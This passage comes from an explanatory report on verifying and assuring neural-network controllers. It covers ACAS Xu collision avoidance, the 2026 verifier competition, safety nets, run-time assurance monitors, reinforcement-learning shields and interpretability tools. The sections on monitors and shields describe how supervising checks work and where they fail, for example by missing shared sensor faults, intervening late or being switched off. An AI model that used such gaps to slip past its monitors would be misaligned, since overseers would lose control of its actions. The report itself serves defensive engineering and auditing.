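The researchers did not think every violation needed correcting. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and they planned to correct the disagreement by retraining. They judged the violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

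The violations of properties 3 and 4 come from three networks that the 2017 study left out. The system uses these networks when its previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least about another minute. Advising no turn is probably right in that situation, but neither property has a condition on vertical separation. An engineer who gets a counterexample therefore has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

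Proofs of properties 3 and 5 can rule out some absurd advisories, but they provide almost no evidence that the system prevents collisions. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, so the network gives the required answer too late for the turn to help. Property 5 covers aircraft 250 to 400 feet apart at the same altitude, where any distance under 500 feet already counts as a near midair collision.

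### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In July 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of them (94 percent). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found counterexamples in 1,182.

The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools solved all 186 queries within the 116-second limit for each query. Reluplex had needed 50 hours to prove property 6, while the tool Vibecheck proved it in about 8 seconds, partly because of better hardware. Reluplex had timed out on property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

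Formal verification can also handle some aviation networks outside collision avoidance. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The properties to be verified include limits on how much small changes in the sensor readings can alter the estimate. Seven tools solved all 62 queries.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the report, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let only one pixel change, so most units could not change sign. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties for two image networks with about 70,000 parameters each. These networks are transformers, whose operations are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had also removed the easiest queries.

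In the competition's main text benchmark, safeNLP, tools verify only a small classifier that runs on a language model's output. The language model converts a sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, sorts the result into one of two classes, such as whether or not a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each property, the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right class everywhere in a box of numbers around a sentence and several rewordings of it. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662.

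Even these results are hard to apply to real sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers the classifier but not the language model that supplies the numbers, so an unusual rewording could produce numbers outside the range the proof covers. Proving that a shop's customer service agent follows the refund policy would be harder still, because nobody knows how to describe every possible refund request as a range of numbers.

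### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single decision. In an encounter, the system makes a new decision every second, and each decision changes the situation for the next. A network that alternated between advising left and right turns until the aircraft collided would still satisfy a property such as "always advise a turn".

Closed-loop verification adds equations for the aircraft's motion. Julian and Kochenderfer developed a method that starts with a range of possible situations and finds every advisory the network could give within it. The method then calculates where the aircraft could be after following each advisory, and repeats the process forward in time. If none of the resulting ranges includes a near midair collision, this proves that none can occur from the starting range. The method makes the ranges slightly too large to avoid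 omitting any possible situation, so an apparent collision may be a false alarm.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from near midair collisions instead. They divided all such collisions into small groups by position, speed and heading. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the network would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no possible earlier situations remained or they reached one in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a safe distance to a collision.

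The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the network. This leaves finitely many inputs, so the computer can run the network on each of them. The calculation does not depend on what is inside the network, so it would also work for other kinds of network with few enough inputs.

Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the own aircraft followed every advisory immediately. Even under these favorable conditions, they could not prove the system safe. They made the grid finer until they found cases in which the original networks, without any rounding, also led to collisions. These networks belong to the same family for which Reluplex had proved property 3. With tighter limits on the own aircraft's speed, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe.

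That proof applies to the original networks only if the aircraft also rounds their inputs. The analysis also checks for a collision only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. The researchers describe how to extend the method to cover the time in between. These limits weaken the proof, but they don't cast doubt on the collisions the researchers found, which anyone can reproduce by running the networks.

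### Proofs about the table

Such a collision could come from a network's mistakes in copying the table or from the table itself. Katz and colleagues cite Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), who had analyzed an ACAS X table and looked for regions where following an advisory could not lead to a collision. They used theorem proving, in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument. Their argument uses symbols for speeds and distances, so its conclusion holds for every value that meets the assumptions.

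A numerical example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates upward at 0.25 g, the aircraft reaches that rate about three seconds later, having climbed 39 feet. It needs another two and a half seconds to reach the 100 feet of vertical separation that avoids a near midair collision. The advisory guarantees separation only if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. With eight seconds' warning, the aircraft would have climbed only 36 feet.

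When the researchers compared the table with their safe regions, they found advisories that did not guarantee separation. These would not necessarily lead to a collision, because the system can strengthen an advisory later and the intruder may turn away. The designers had not required the table to guarantee separation, and minimizing an expected cost can mean accepting a small chance of collision to avoid many unnecessary alerts.

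A network that copied the table perfectly would copy these advisories too, so agreement with a reference does not guarantee safety. Nor does disagreement always make a network less safe, since the single network that Julian and colleagues trained disagreed with its table in about 2 percent of states and still had fewer near midair collisions than the table in simulation.

### Properties of camera images

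Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer, because nobody can define a school bus as a range of pixel values. In the transformer benchmark, for example, each color value may change by 1/255 of its full range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

Such a proof covers one image and its near copies, so it provides no guarantee for a different photograph. It also doesn't show that the network's classification is correct. The two transformers in the benchmark classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

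Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. One network in Ladner and colleagues' report classifies 83.5 percent of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66 percent for changes of up to 2/255. For another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Networks with stronger guarantees can thus be considerably less accurate on ordinary images.

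Another approach is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. One benchmark does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The image generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the steering controller as one network, so a property can refer directly to the aircraft's position. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other.

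The proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the stated range. It does not cover a real image with glare, snow or a worn center line if the generator cannot produce a similar one. An auditor would need separate evidence that the generated images represent what the camera will record.

### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Verifiers often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, so rounding on the aircraft's computer could still reverse a choice between two close scores. One remedy is to prove that the winning score leads by more than the largest possible rounding error.

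Verifiers can make rounding errors too. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the errors small but acknowledge that these do not guarantee a correct result. Their results for property 2 may contain such an error. They tested the property on 36 networks and proved it for one, but the 2026 tools appear to have proved it for two of the same networks. A difference in how the two groups encoded the property could also explain the discrepancy.

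Rounding caused enough disputes that the competition changed its rules in 2026. The organizers now run the network on each claimed counterexample themselves. The input must lie exactly within the property's range. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN made one mistake, on a benchmark whose designers had deliberately planted hard-to-find counterexamples.

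A false proof is harder to expose than a false counterexample, because someone must find an input that refutes it. In the competition, a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have used a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The results could not show which, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal faulty verifiers.

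The organizers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check. An auditor could then trust a small checking program instead of the verifier. This is becoming more important as AI models write more of the software. Over two months, two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. It made no recorded errors in the main track, but that is weaker evidence than a checked proof for each result.

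### Properties that nobody wrote

Even a perfect verifier checks only the properties it is given. The conditions of property 3 cover about one forty-millionth of a network's input range by volume. Property 7 covers its network's whole input range, which made it much harder to verify in 2017, and it turned out to be false. A developer who chose only narrow properties could report many proofs while leaving most of the operational design domain unexamined.

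Proofs about a network omit some situations because the network has no inputs for them. The ACAS Xu networks receive data about one intruder, so no property of a single network can show what happens when two intruders require opposite turns. They also have no input for whether the intruder is turning. A closed-loop proof can cover a turning intruder only if the engineers include one in their equations of motion.

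An auditor can reduce the risk of gaps by linking each requirement to a property and then checking which parts of the domain no property covers. Traceability for conventional software involves the same work, and it also depends on the requirements being complete. Some of the ACAS Xu properties would fail such a review, because no sensible requirement would have a collision avoidance system begin turning less than a second before impact.

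A newer version of the competition's specification language can also express properties that involve several networks. A regulator could use it to ask whether a retrained network ever chooses a different advisory from the approved network, anywhere in the domain. The regulator would not have to list separate properties, but a proof that the two networks always agree would also mean that the new one had kept every fault of the old one.

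## Comparing every case with the reference logic, and checking at run time

If a table gives the right action for every state on a finite grid, a computer can compare a network with the table at every state and store a correction wherever the two differ. With these corrections, the network matches the table at every grid point. Most rules don't have such a table, but developers can instead run a monitor that checks each action the policy proposes and substitutes a safe one if the proposed action would break the rule.

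### Building and querying a safety net

Engineers call the stored corrections a safety net. In outline, the procedure is:

```
build:  for every state s on the grid:
            if network(s) ≠ table(s), store s with table(s)

query:  if the state is outside the approved ranges, hand over to another system
        s = the grid point nearest to the state
        if s is in the store, use the stored advisory
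        otherwise, use network(s)
```

The system uses the network's answer only where the comparison has already shown it to be right. A worse network needs more corrections but doesn't make the system less accurate.

Christensen and colleagues built two safety nets of this kind in 2026, for VerticalCAS and for HorizontalCAS, a similar open-source system that advises turns. They trained small networks on the entire grid and kept the best of five attempts for each. They didn't hold back the data normally used to check whether a network has just memorized its examples, because the aim was to memorize the table. The sizes below are in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5 percent larger than megabytes.

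| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

VerticalCAS needs about 800,000 corrections, which take up nearly all of its memory. Both systems were fast enough on a workstation's processor. HorizontalCAS took 20 microseconds per answer and VerticalCAS took 46, while the aircraft needs one answer per second.

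The researchers compare these sizes with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. The safety nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller than that, but the 4 GiB table belongs to a much larger system. A plain table for the same two grids, storing each state's advisory in one byte, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in each case less than the corresponding safety net. Such a table would omit the scores of the other actions, but so do these networks, which learned only to pick the best action. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS safety net to about 20 MiB.

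### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. HorizontalCAS has grid points at distances of 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so it rounds an intruder's distance of 43,900 feet down to 40,000 and a distance of 44,100 feet up to 48,000. Its grid bearings are 9 degrees apart, so at 21,000 feet, rounding the bearing can shift the intruder's apparent position sideways by about 1,650 feet.

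Whether this rounding departs from the original system depends on how the original uses its table. According to Christensen and colleagues, the earlier table-based versions interpolate, blending the scores of neighboring grid points. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, and a weak left turn scores 7 at both. Four-tenths of the way along, interpolation gives "clear of conflict" a score of 6, so the system advises the turn. With rounding, the system uses the scores at the nearer point and advises no turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) instead describes ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point, in which case rounding to the same grid matches the original.

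Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) covered the space between the points in an earlier study, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the range of situations into boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, a verifier worked out every advisory the network could give inside it. The network passed if each of these was also the table's advisory at one of the corners. If the verifier could not confirm this, the box went into the safety net. A weak verifier therefore increases the memory needed but does not make the system less safe.

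The researchers kept the problem manageable by fixing the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and setting the time until loss of vertical separation to zero. That left 304,000 boxes. The two network designs they selected agreed with the table 95.4 and 95.8 percent of the time.

When the corners of a box have different advisories, the test accepts any of them, which gives the network some leeway near the table's decision boundaries. In 87 percent of the boxes, the table had only one advisory, and the network had to give it throughout the box.

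Letting the speeds vary makes the work much harder. *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from the Toulouse research institute ANITI, reports proofs for 84 to 94 percent of the 304,000 boxes across four set-ups. With both speeds free, there were about 36.8 million boxes. Two set-ups proved about 93 percent of these, in 3 days and 29 days, while another would have needed more than a year. Even the better result leaves 2.4 million unproved boxes to store. Each is defined by two opposite corners with five coordinates each, so at four bytes per number the boxes alone would take up about 97 megabytes.

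### The argument for certification

EASA's learning assurance objectives include a bound on generalization. Christensen and colleagues argue that this bound is zero for a safety net, because the computer has already checked every grid point and there are no new inputs. They also count the comparison as requirements-based verification, since the table is the requirement, and as evidence of stability, robustness and complete testing. EASA's June 2026 proposal splits the generalization objective into a bound in advance and a check afterward. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a safety net automatically satisfies only the check.

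Some of these claims need more evidence. Sensor noise can move the measured state to a neighboring grid point where the table gives a different advisory, and checking each point separately does not show how often this would happen. The comparison also has to cover the program on the aircraft, since a rounding difference could change the network's choice at a point with no stored correction. Developers could repeat the comparison on the aircraft's hardware. At 46 microseconds per answer, checking all of VerticalCAS would take 28 minutes, and a computer 100 times slower would finish in two days.

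An assurance case sets out the whole argument for a regulator. It links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it, and it can also record doubts that would defeat the claim. Damour and colleagues drew one up for ACAS Xu with 120 elements. Its central part looks roughly like this:

```
Claim:      the new system behaves as the table requires
Reasoning:  every box is either proved or stored
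Evidence:   the verifier's results and the list of stored boxes
Doubt:      matching a standard table may not be enough
Evidence:   simulated encounters comparing the new system with the table
```

A regulator can then challenge a particular step, for example by asking for proof that the program never skips a stored box. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* to fit the draft of the industry standard ED-324. They warned that parts of the argument might have to change once the standard was final.

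### What "100 percent correct" leaves out

The 2026 paper describes its safety nets' outputs as 100 percent correct across the discretized input space. Its two test systems are much simpler than the real ones. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from zero to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second). Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full system would have about 1.2 billion states in each partition (the part of the problem that one network handles), compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

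If networks for the full system were still right 99.65 percent of the time, each partition would need 4.2 million corrections. The compact format the researchers suggest for HorizontalCAS uses 13 bytes per correction, so the corrections would take up 55 megabytes per partition, or 2.2 gigabytes for 40 partitions. The flight management computer they use for comparison has 512 megabytes. They say a production version would be considerably larger than their prototypes.

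Boniol and colleagues avoid the need for corrections by compressing the table exactly. They write each state as a string of bits and turn the table into a binary decision diagram, a tree of yes-or-no questions about the bits, with identical branches merged. For example, evaluating "(x and y) or (y and z)" can start with y and stop if y is false. Each of the five ACAS Xu tables they compressed has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes. The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, about 12 megabytes in total, and reproduce every advisory.

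The researchers generated about 1.5 million lines of C code from the diagrams and checked the program against every entry in the tables. The program consists of explicit branches, but no inspector could read it as a rule. The diagrams omit the scores, as do the networks in the 2026 safety nets. ACAS Xu combines scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders, so the diagrams can handle only one. Memory alone is therefore a weak reason to use a neural network for encounters with one intruder, though a network that learns the scores might still be useful when there are several.

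Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the older ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of the states where it advises no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of the states where it requires a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from version differences, because the networks imitate an early prototype.

A perfect copy also keeps the table's faults. According to Boniol and colleagues, the tables violate several of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the networks. Property 5 requires a strong right turn for a near intruder approaching from the left, but two of the five tables break it. Katz and colleagues had proved this property for some of the networks but did not test it on all 45. The tables satisfy property 8, which the network violated, so a safety net would correct that violation but reproduce the tables' violations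 of property 5.

Building a safety net requires a table of the right answer for every state, and nobody has one for the Texas school bus rule or for sepsis treatment. Engineers can still enforce individual rules if they can write them in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a final layer that changes any answer that would break a stated constraint. With this layer, all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfied the constraints that applied to them. The layer guarantees nothing about situations the constraints do not cover.

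### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for a system that supervises an untrusted function while it operates. A monitor watches the aircraft's state, and a trusted backup controller takes over if leaving that function in control would be unsafe. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the backup does not have to do everything the learned controller can. A backup that can only level the wings and climb may be enough to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

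The main standard is F3269, from the standards body ASTM. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. The 2017 edition covered only uncrewed aircraft. An FAA engineer co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the reasoning behind the revision. But developers can rely on a standard for certification only if the authority accepts it for that purpose.

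The standard still requires conventional assurance. According to the scope listed by the AI Standards Hub, the run-time assurance components must meet the design assurance level set by the safety assessment. If a failure could be catastrophic, the monitor and backup may need to meet all the level A requirements, including traceability and MC/DC. This is feasible because both can be written as ordinary code. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the architecture to keep these from affecting safety.

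### A worked intervention

Run-time assurance has flown on a fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if a backup maneuver began immediately. In these tests, the maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. The system finds the smallest margin, h, by which the aircraft would stay within its limits during the maneuver, and uses it to blend the pilot's command with the backup's:

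command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command
λ = e^(−βh)

A negative h counts as zero, and β sets how early the system begins to intervene. Suppose β is 0.01 per foot and the pilot is pushing the nose down toward a minimum altitude by commanding 0.5 g, while the backup maneuver calls for 2 g.

| Margin (h) | Backup's share (λ) | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | Under 0.01% | 0.50 g |
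| 200 ft | 14% | 0.70 g |
| 50 ft | 61% | 1.41 g |
| 0 ft | 100% | 2.00 g |

The pilot notices nothing until the aircraft nears the limit, when control passes smoothly to the backup. Control returns to the pilot once the aircraft has more room. Switching completely to the backup at a fixed margin would be simpler and easier to analyze, but more disruptive.

In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the system had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. Its commands always stayed within that range, but the measured load went outside it by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

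The researchers count all 14 test points as successes. Even if these had been random samples of ordinary flying, 14 successes in 14 tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A human flew the aircraft in every test. The blending formula works the same way for commands from a neural network, but a network might make different demands on the system, for instance by changing its commands much faster than a person could.

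### Shielding in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a similar mechanism a shield. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues for the idea. A shield lists the permitted actions in each state and allows the policy's choice if it is on the list. Otherwise the system must choose a permitted action, and in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it takes the one the policy scores highest.

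*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that computes these lists from a model of the environment and a safety property. In one example, an agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. The toolkit calculates the risk of each action, which is the chance that the agent will ever reach the lava after taking it, even if it then acts as safely as possible. The researchers trained agents with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001. Suppose that moving left has a risk of 0.02, moving forward 0.004 and moving right 0.0005. The 0.01 limit blocks only the move left, and the 0.001 limit also blocks the move forward, so the agent can only move right.

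Limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the risk of the whole journey. Suppose an agent walks along the edge with an independent 1 percent chance of slipping in at each step. Every step would pass the looser limit, but after 100 steps the agent would have a 63 percent chance of having fallen in. An auditor should ask whether a stated risk applies to one decision or to the whole period of operation.

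The shield's guarantee also depends on its model. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the calculated risks are too low. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* addresses this by updating the model with new data as the agent learns. But to gather that data, the agent must try unfamiliar actions, some of which may be unsafe.

Training with a shield can also leave a policy dependent on it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* presents a benefit of shielding, which is that the agent can concentrate on its task without having to learn to avoid danger. But the same agent may be unsafe if someone later removes the shield or loosens its limits. Test results for the shielded system therefore don't apply to the policy alone, and the system needs new tests if the shield changes.

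### Needless and late interventions

A cautious monitor can interrupt many safe actions. Suppose it checks a decision every second and wrongly rejects one safe decision in 100,000. That would cause a needless intervention about every 28 hours. If danger arose once every 10,000 hours, there would be 360 needless interventions for every necessary one. Needless interventions can cause harm, for example if an unexpected turn takes an aircraft into another's path. They also give operators a reason to switch the monitor off.

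A monitor that waits longer will interrupt less often but may act too late. In the earlier example of an advisory to climb, a monitor that rejected the network's advisory with eight seconds left would correctly identify the danger, but too late to guarantee separation. Guardrails avoids this problem, within the accuracy of its model, by checking that the backup maneuver would still work if it started now. A rule that checks only the present distance can't ensure this.

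The timing is harder still if a person has to carry out the intervention. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor for test pilots flying aircraft whose behavior engineers only partly understand. The alert has to come early enough for the pilot to abort the maneuver. The researchers use simulated flights to learn which conditions precede a violation and to set the alert threshold statistically. The resulting error rate is reliable only if real flights resemble the simulated ones.

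### Faults the monitor shares or adds

A monitor can act only on what its sensors report. If a car's camera system misses the school bus on 1 approach in 100, and the monitor relies on the same system, both will miss the bus and the car will drive past. Adding a separate sensor that also misses 1 bus in 100 would cut the chance of missing the bus to 1 in 10,000 only if the two failed independently, and fog or a parked truck could block both. Designers of conventional aircraft have long had to divide safety requirements among components, and Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examine how these designers' usual architectures work with machine-learned functions.

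Some monitors look for camera images that differ from the training data, but a network can read an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar one. According to ANITI's slides, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can discard correct outputs, and the best such detector is not always the best at catching the network's errors. Developers should therefore measure how many of the network's dangerous mistakes a monitor catches and how many good outputs it rejects, at the threshold it will use in operation.

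The monitor's own code can also be wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. Engineers wrote the conditions in a specialized language, and a program translated them into C code. A verification tool then proved that the C code matched the original conditions, but not that those conditions were the right ones. The team also used randomized tests to check that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

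A monitor can also log every proposed action, the result of each check and the action finally taken. An auditor can use the log to estimate how often the policy would have broken the rule without the monitor, and to see whether a retrained version needs more interventions than the old one.

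## Evidence from inside the model: interpretability and auditor access

A monitor's log can show which forbidden actions a policy proposed, but not why. With explicit logic, an inspector could trace each forbidden action to a faulty branch. Researchers have tried to trace the actions of learned policies in a similar way, either by training a readable model to imitate the policy or by studying the policy's weights and internal signals. Their results are precise for very small networks and much less reliable for large language models.

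### Extracting a decision tree

A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model that developers train to imitate a learned policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that produces a decision tree:

```
run the network and record each state with the network's action
repeat:
    draw examples from the record, favoring states where a mistake is costly
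    train a decision tree on those examples
    let the tree act, and record the states it reaches
    label those states with the action the network would have taken
keep the tree that performs best in validation
```

The tree has to choose its own actions because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would never get into. Each example's weight is the gap between the scores of the network's action and the worst available action. If those scores are 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst action would lose the game and scores 0, the weight is 10, and the example is 100 times as likely to be drawn.

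| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Each node is either a threshold test or an action, so the pole-balancing tree has one test and two actions. That tree is easy to read, but few people could follow one with 9,757 nodes. An older method needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. Smaller trees may still be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER does not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

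The tree for Atari Pong takes seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, not the screen's pixels. A similar tree for driving would still need a vision system to detect whether a school bus was showing its signal.

### What a proof about the tree covers

Trees are much easier to verify than networks. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check whether their tree for simplified Pong could ever lose. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. After they either added a test to the tree or lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof for the pole-balancing tree took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only the first ten time steps and uses a simplified model of the motion.

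The original network did not fail on the tree's counterexample. The researchers point out that they could not tell whether it failed on others, so neither the counterexample nor the later proof established anything about the network.

Suppose a decision tree obeys a rule in all of 10,000 situations and chooses the same action as the network in 99 percent of them. The network then also obeys the rule in those 9,900 situations, but the tree's compliance doesn't show whether the network obeys it in the other 100. If the rule applies in only 50 of the 10,000 situations, all 50 could be among those 100, and the network could break the rule every time it applies. An auditor should therefore measure agreement separately for the situations where the rule applies.

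Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the copy that agrees more with the best policy earns less reward. The best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left makes only one different choice and collects nothing, while a copy that always walks right disagrees at nearly every step but collects almost the full reward at the other end. *MoËT* (2019) accordingly measures a surrogate's reward separately from its fidelity, meaning how closely it follows the original. Fidelity matters to an auditor who uses the tree as evidence about a network. It stops mattering if the developer deploys the tree itself, because a proof about the tree then applies directly to the policy in use.

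### Readable models in place of explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case for deploying readable models. An explanation that matched a model in every case would amount to the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and its users do not know which. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending.

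A common objection to readable models is that they perform worse on harder tasks. The robot's tree, even with nearly 10,000 nodes, scored 4 percent less than its network. In collision avoidance, the 100-megabyte trees that Julian and colleagues tried differed from the reference table about three times as often as their neural network did.

Both sides can be right, because the loss varies so much between tasks. When a three-node tree balances the pole as well as a network does, a regulator could reasonably ask why the developer wants to certify the network. A tree with thousands of nodes may still be worth deploying if it makes a proof possible, but its readability is a weak reason to choose it.

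### Attribution maps

If the network stays in use, an auditor can ask which parts of an input affected its decision. An attribution map assigns each part, such as a pixel in an image, a number for its influence. Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if that part changed slightly.

Gradients can mislead even when they are calculated exactly. In the hand-built alerting network from the first section, an intruder 20 seconds away with small expected miss distances is so far inside the alerting region that a slight change in time or in either distance leaves the score at 1. All three gradients are therefore zero, and a map of them would be blank, although the alert depends on all three conditions. At 34.5 seconds, the map would show influence only from time, and an auditor could not work out the rule from either map.

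Some popular methods have a worse problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another. The networks became useless, but methods such as guided backpropagation kept producing nearly the same maps, which mostly traced the edges of objects. Such maps cannot be evidence of what a network has learned. Plain gradients passed the test, but passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. A regulator who accepts explanations as evidence should ask for the results of such tests.

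### Probes and interventions

A probe tests whether a network represents one particular predicate, such as whether a bus signal is on. The auditor runs the network on labeled images and records its activations, which are the outputs of its internal units. The auditor then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the activations contain the information.

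The network may still not use that information. Suppose that a driving network has one unit that is 1 when the bus signal is on and another that is 1 when the car ahead has stopped:

```
brake = ReLU(1 × car_ahead_stopped + 0 × signal_on)
```

Suppose a driving network encodes a bus's stop signal but brakes only in response to the car ahead. A probe for the signal would be right every time, even though the signal has no effect on braking. If the car ahead nearly always stopped for the bus in the training data, the network would also do well in tests that resemble that data, but it would drive past the bus when there was no car ahead.

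The auditor can expose the fault by intervening on the network while it runs. Forcing signal_on from 1 to 0 doesn't change the braking, but forcing car_ahead_stopped to 0 does. In a large network, a predicate usually involves many units, so researchers shift all of them in the direction the probe uses. The result must be interpreted carefully, because the shift can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal driving.

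Auditors can also change the model's input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents a system that finds unexpected behavior in language models and edits the prompt to look for its cause. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

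The researchers then tested whether tools that read activations could help another AI model predict the effect of such edits. They tried a tool that answers questions about activations, one that describes them in ordinary language, and sparse autoencoders, which break them down into a list of recognizable concepts. None improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant concept and the behavior, but rarely the connection between them. When an edit did change the behavior, the ordinary-language descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6 percent of the time.

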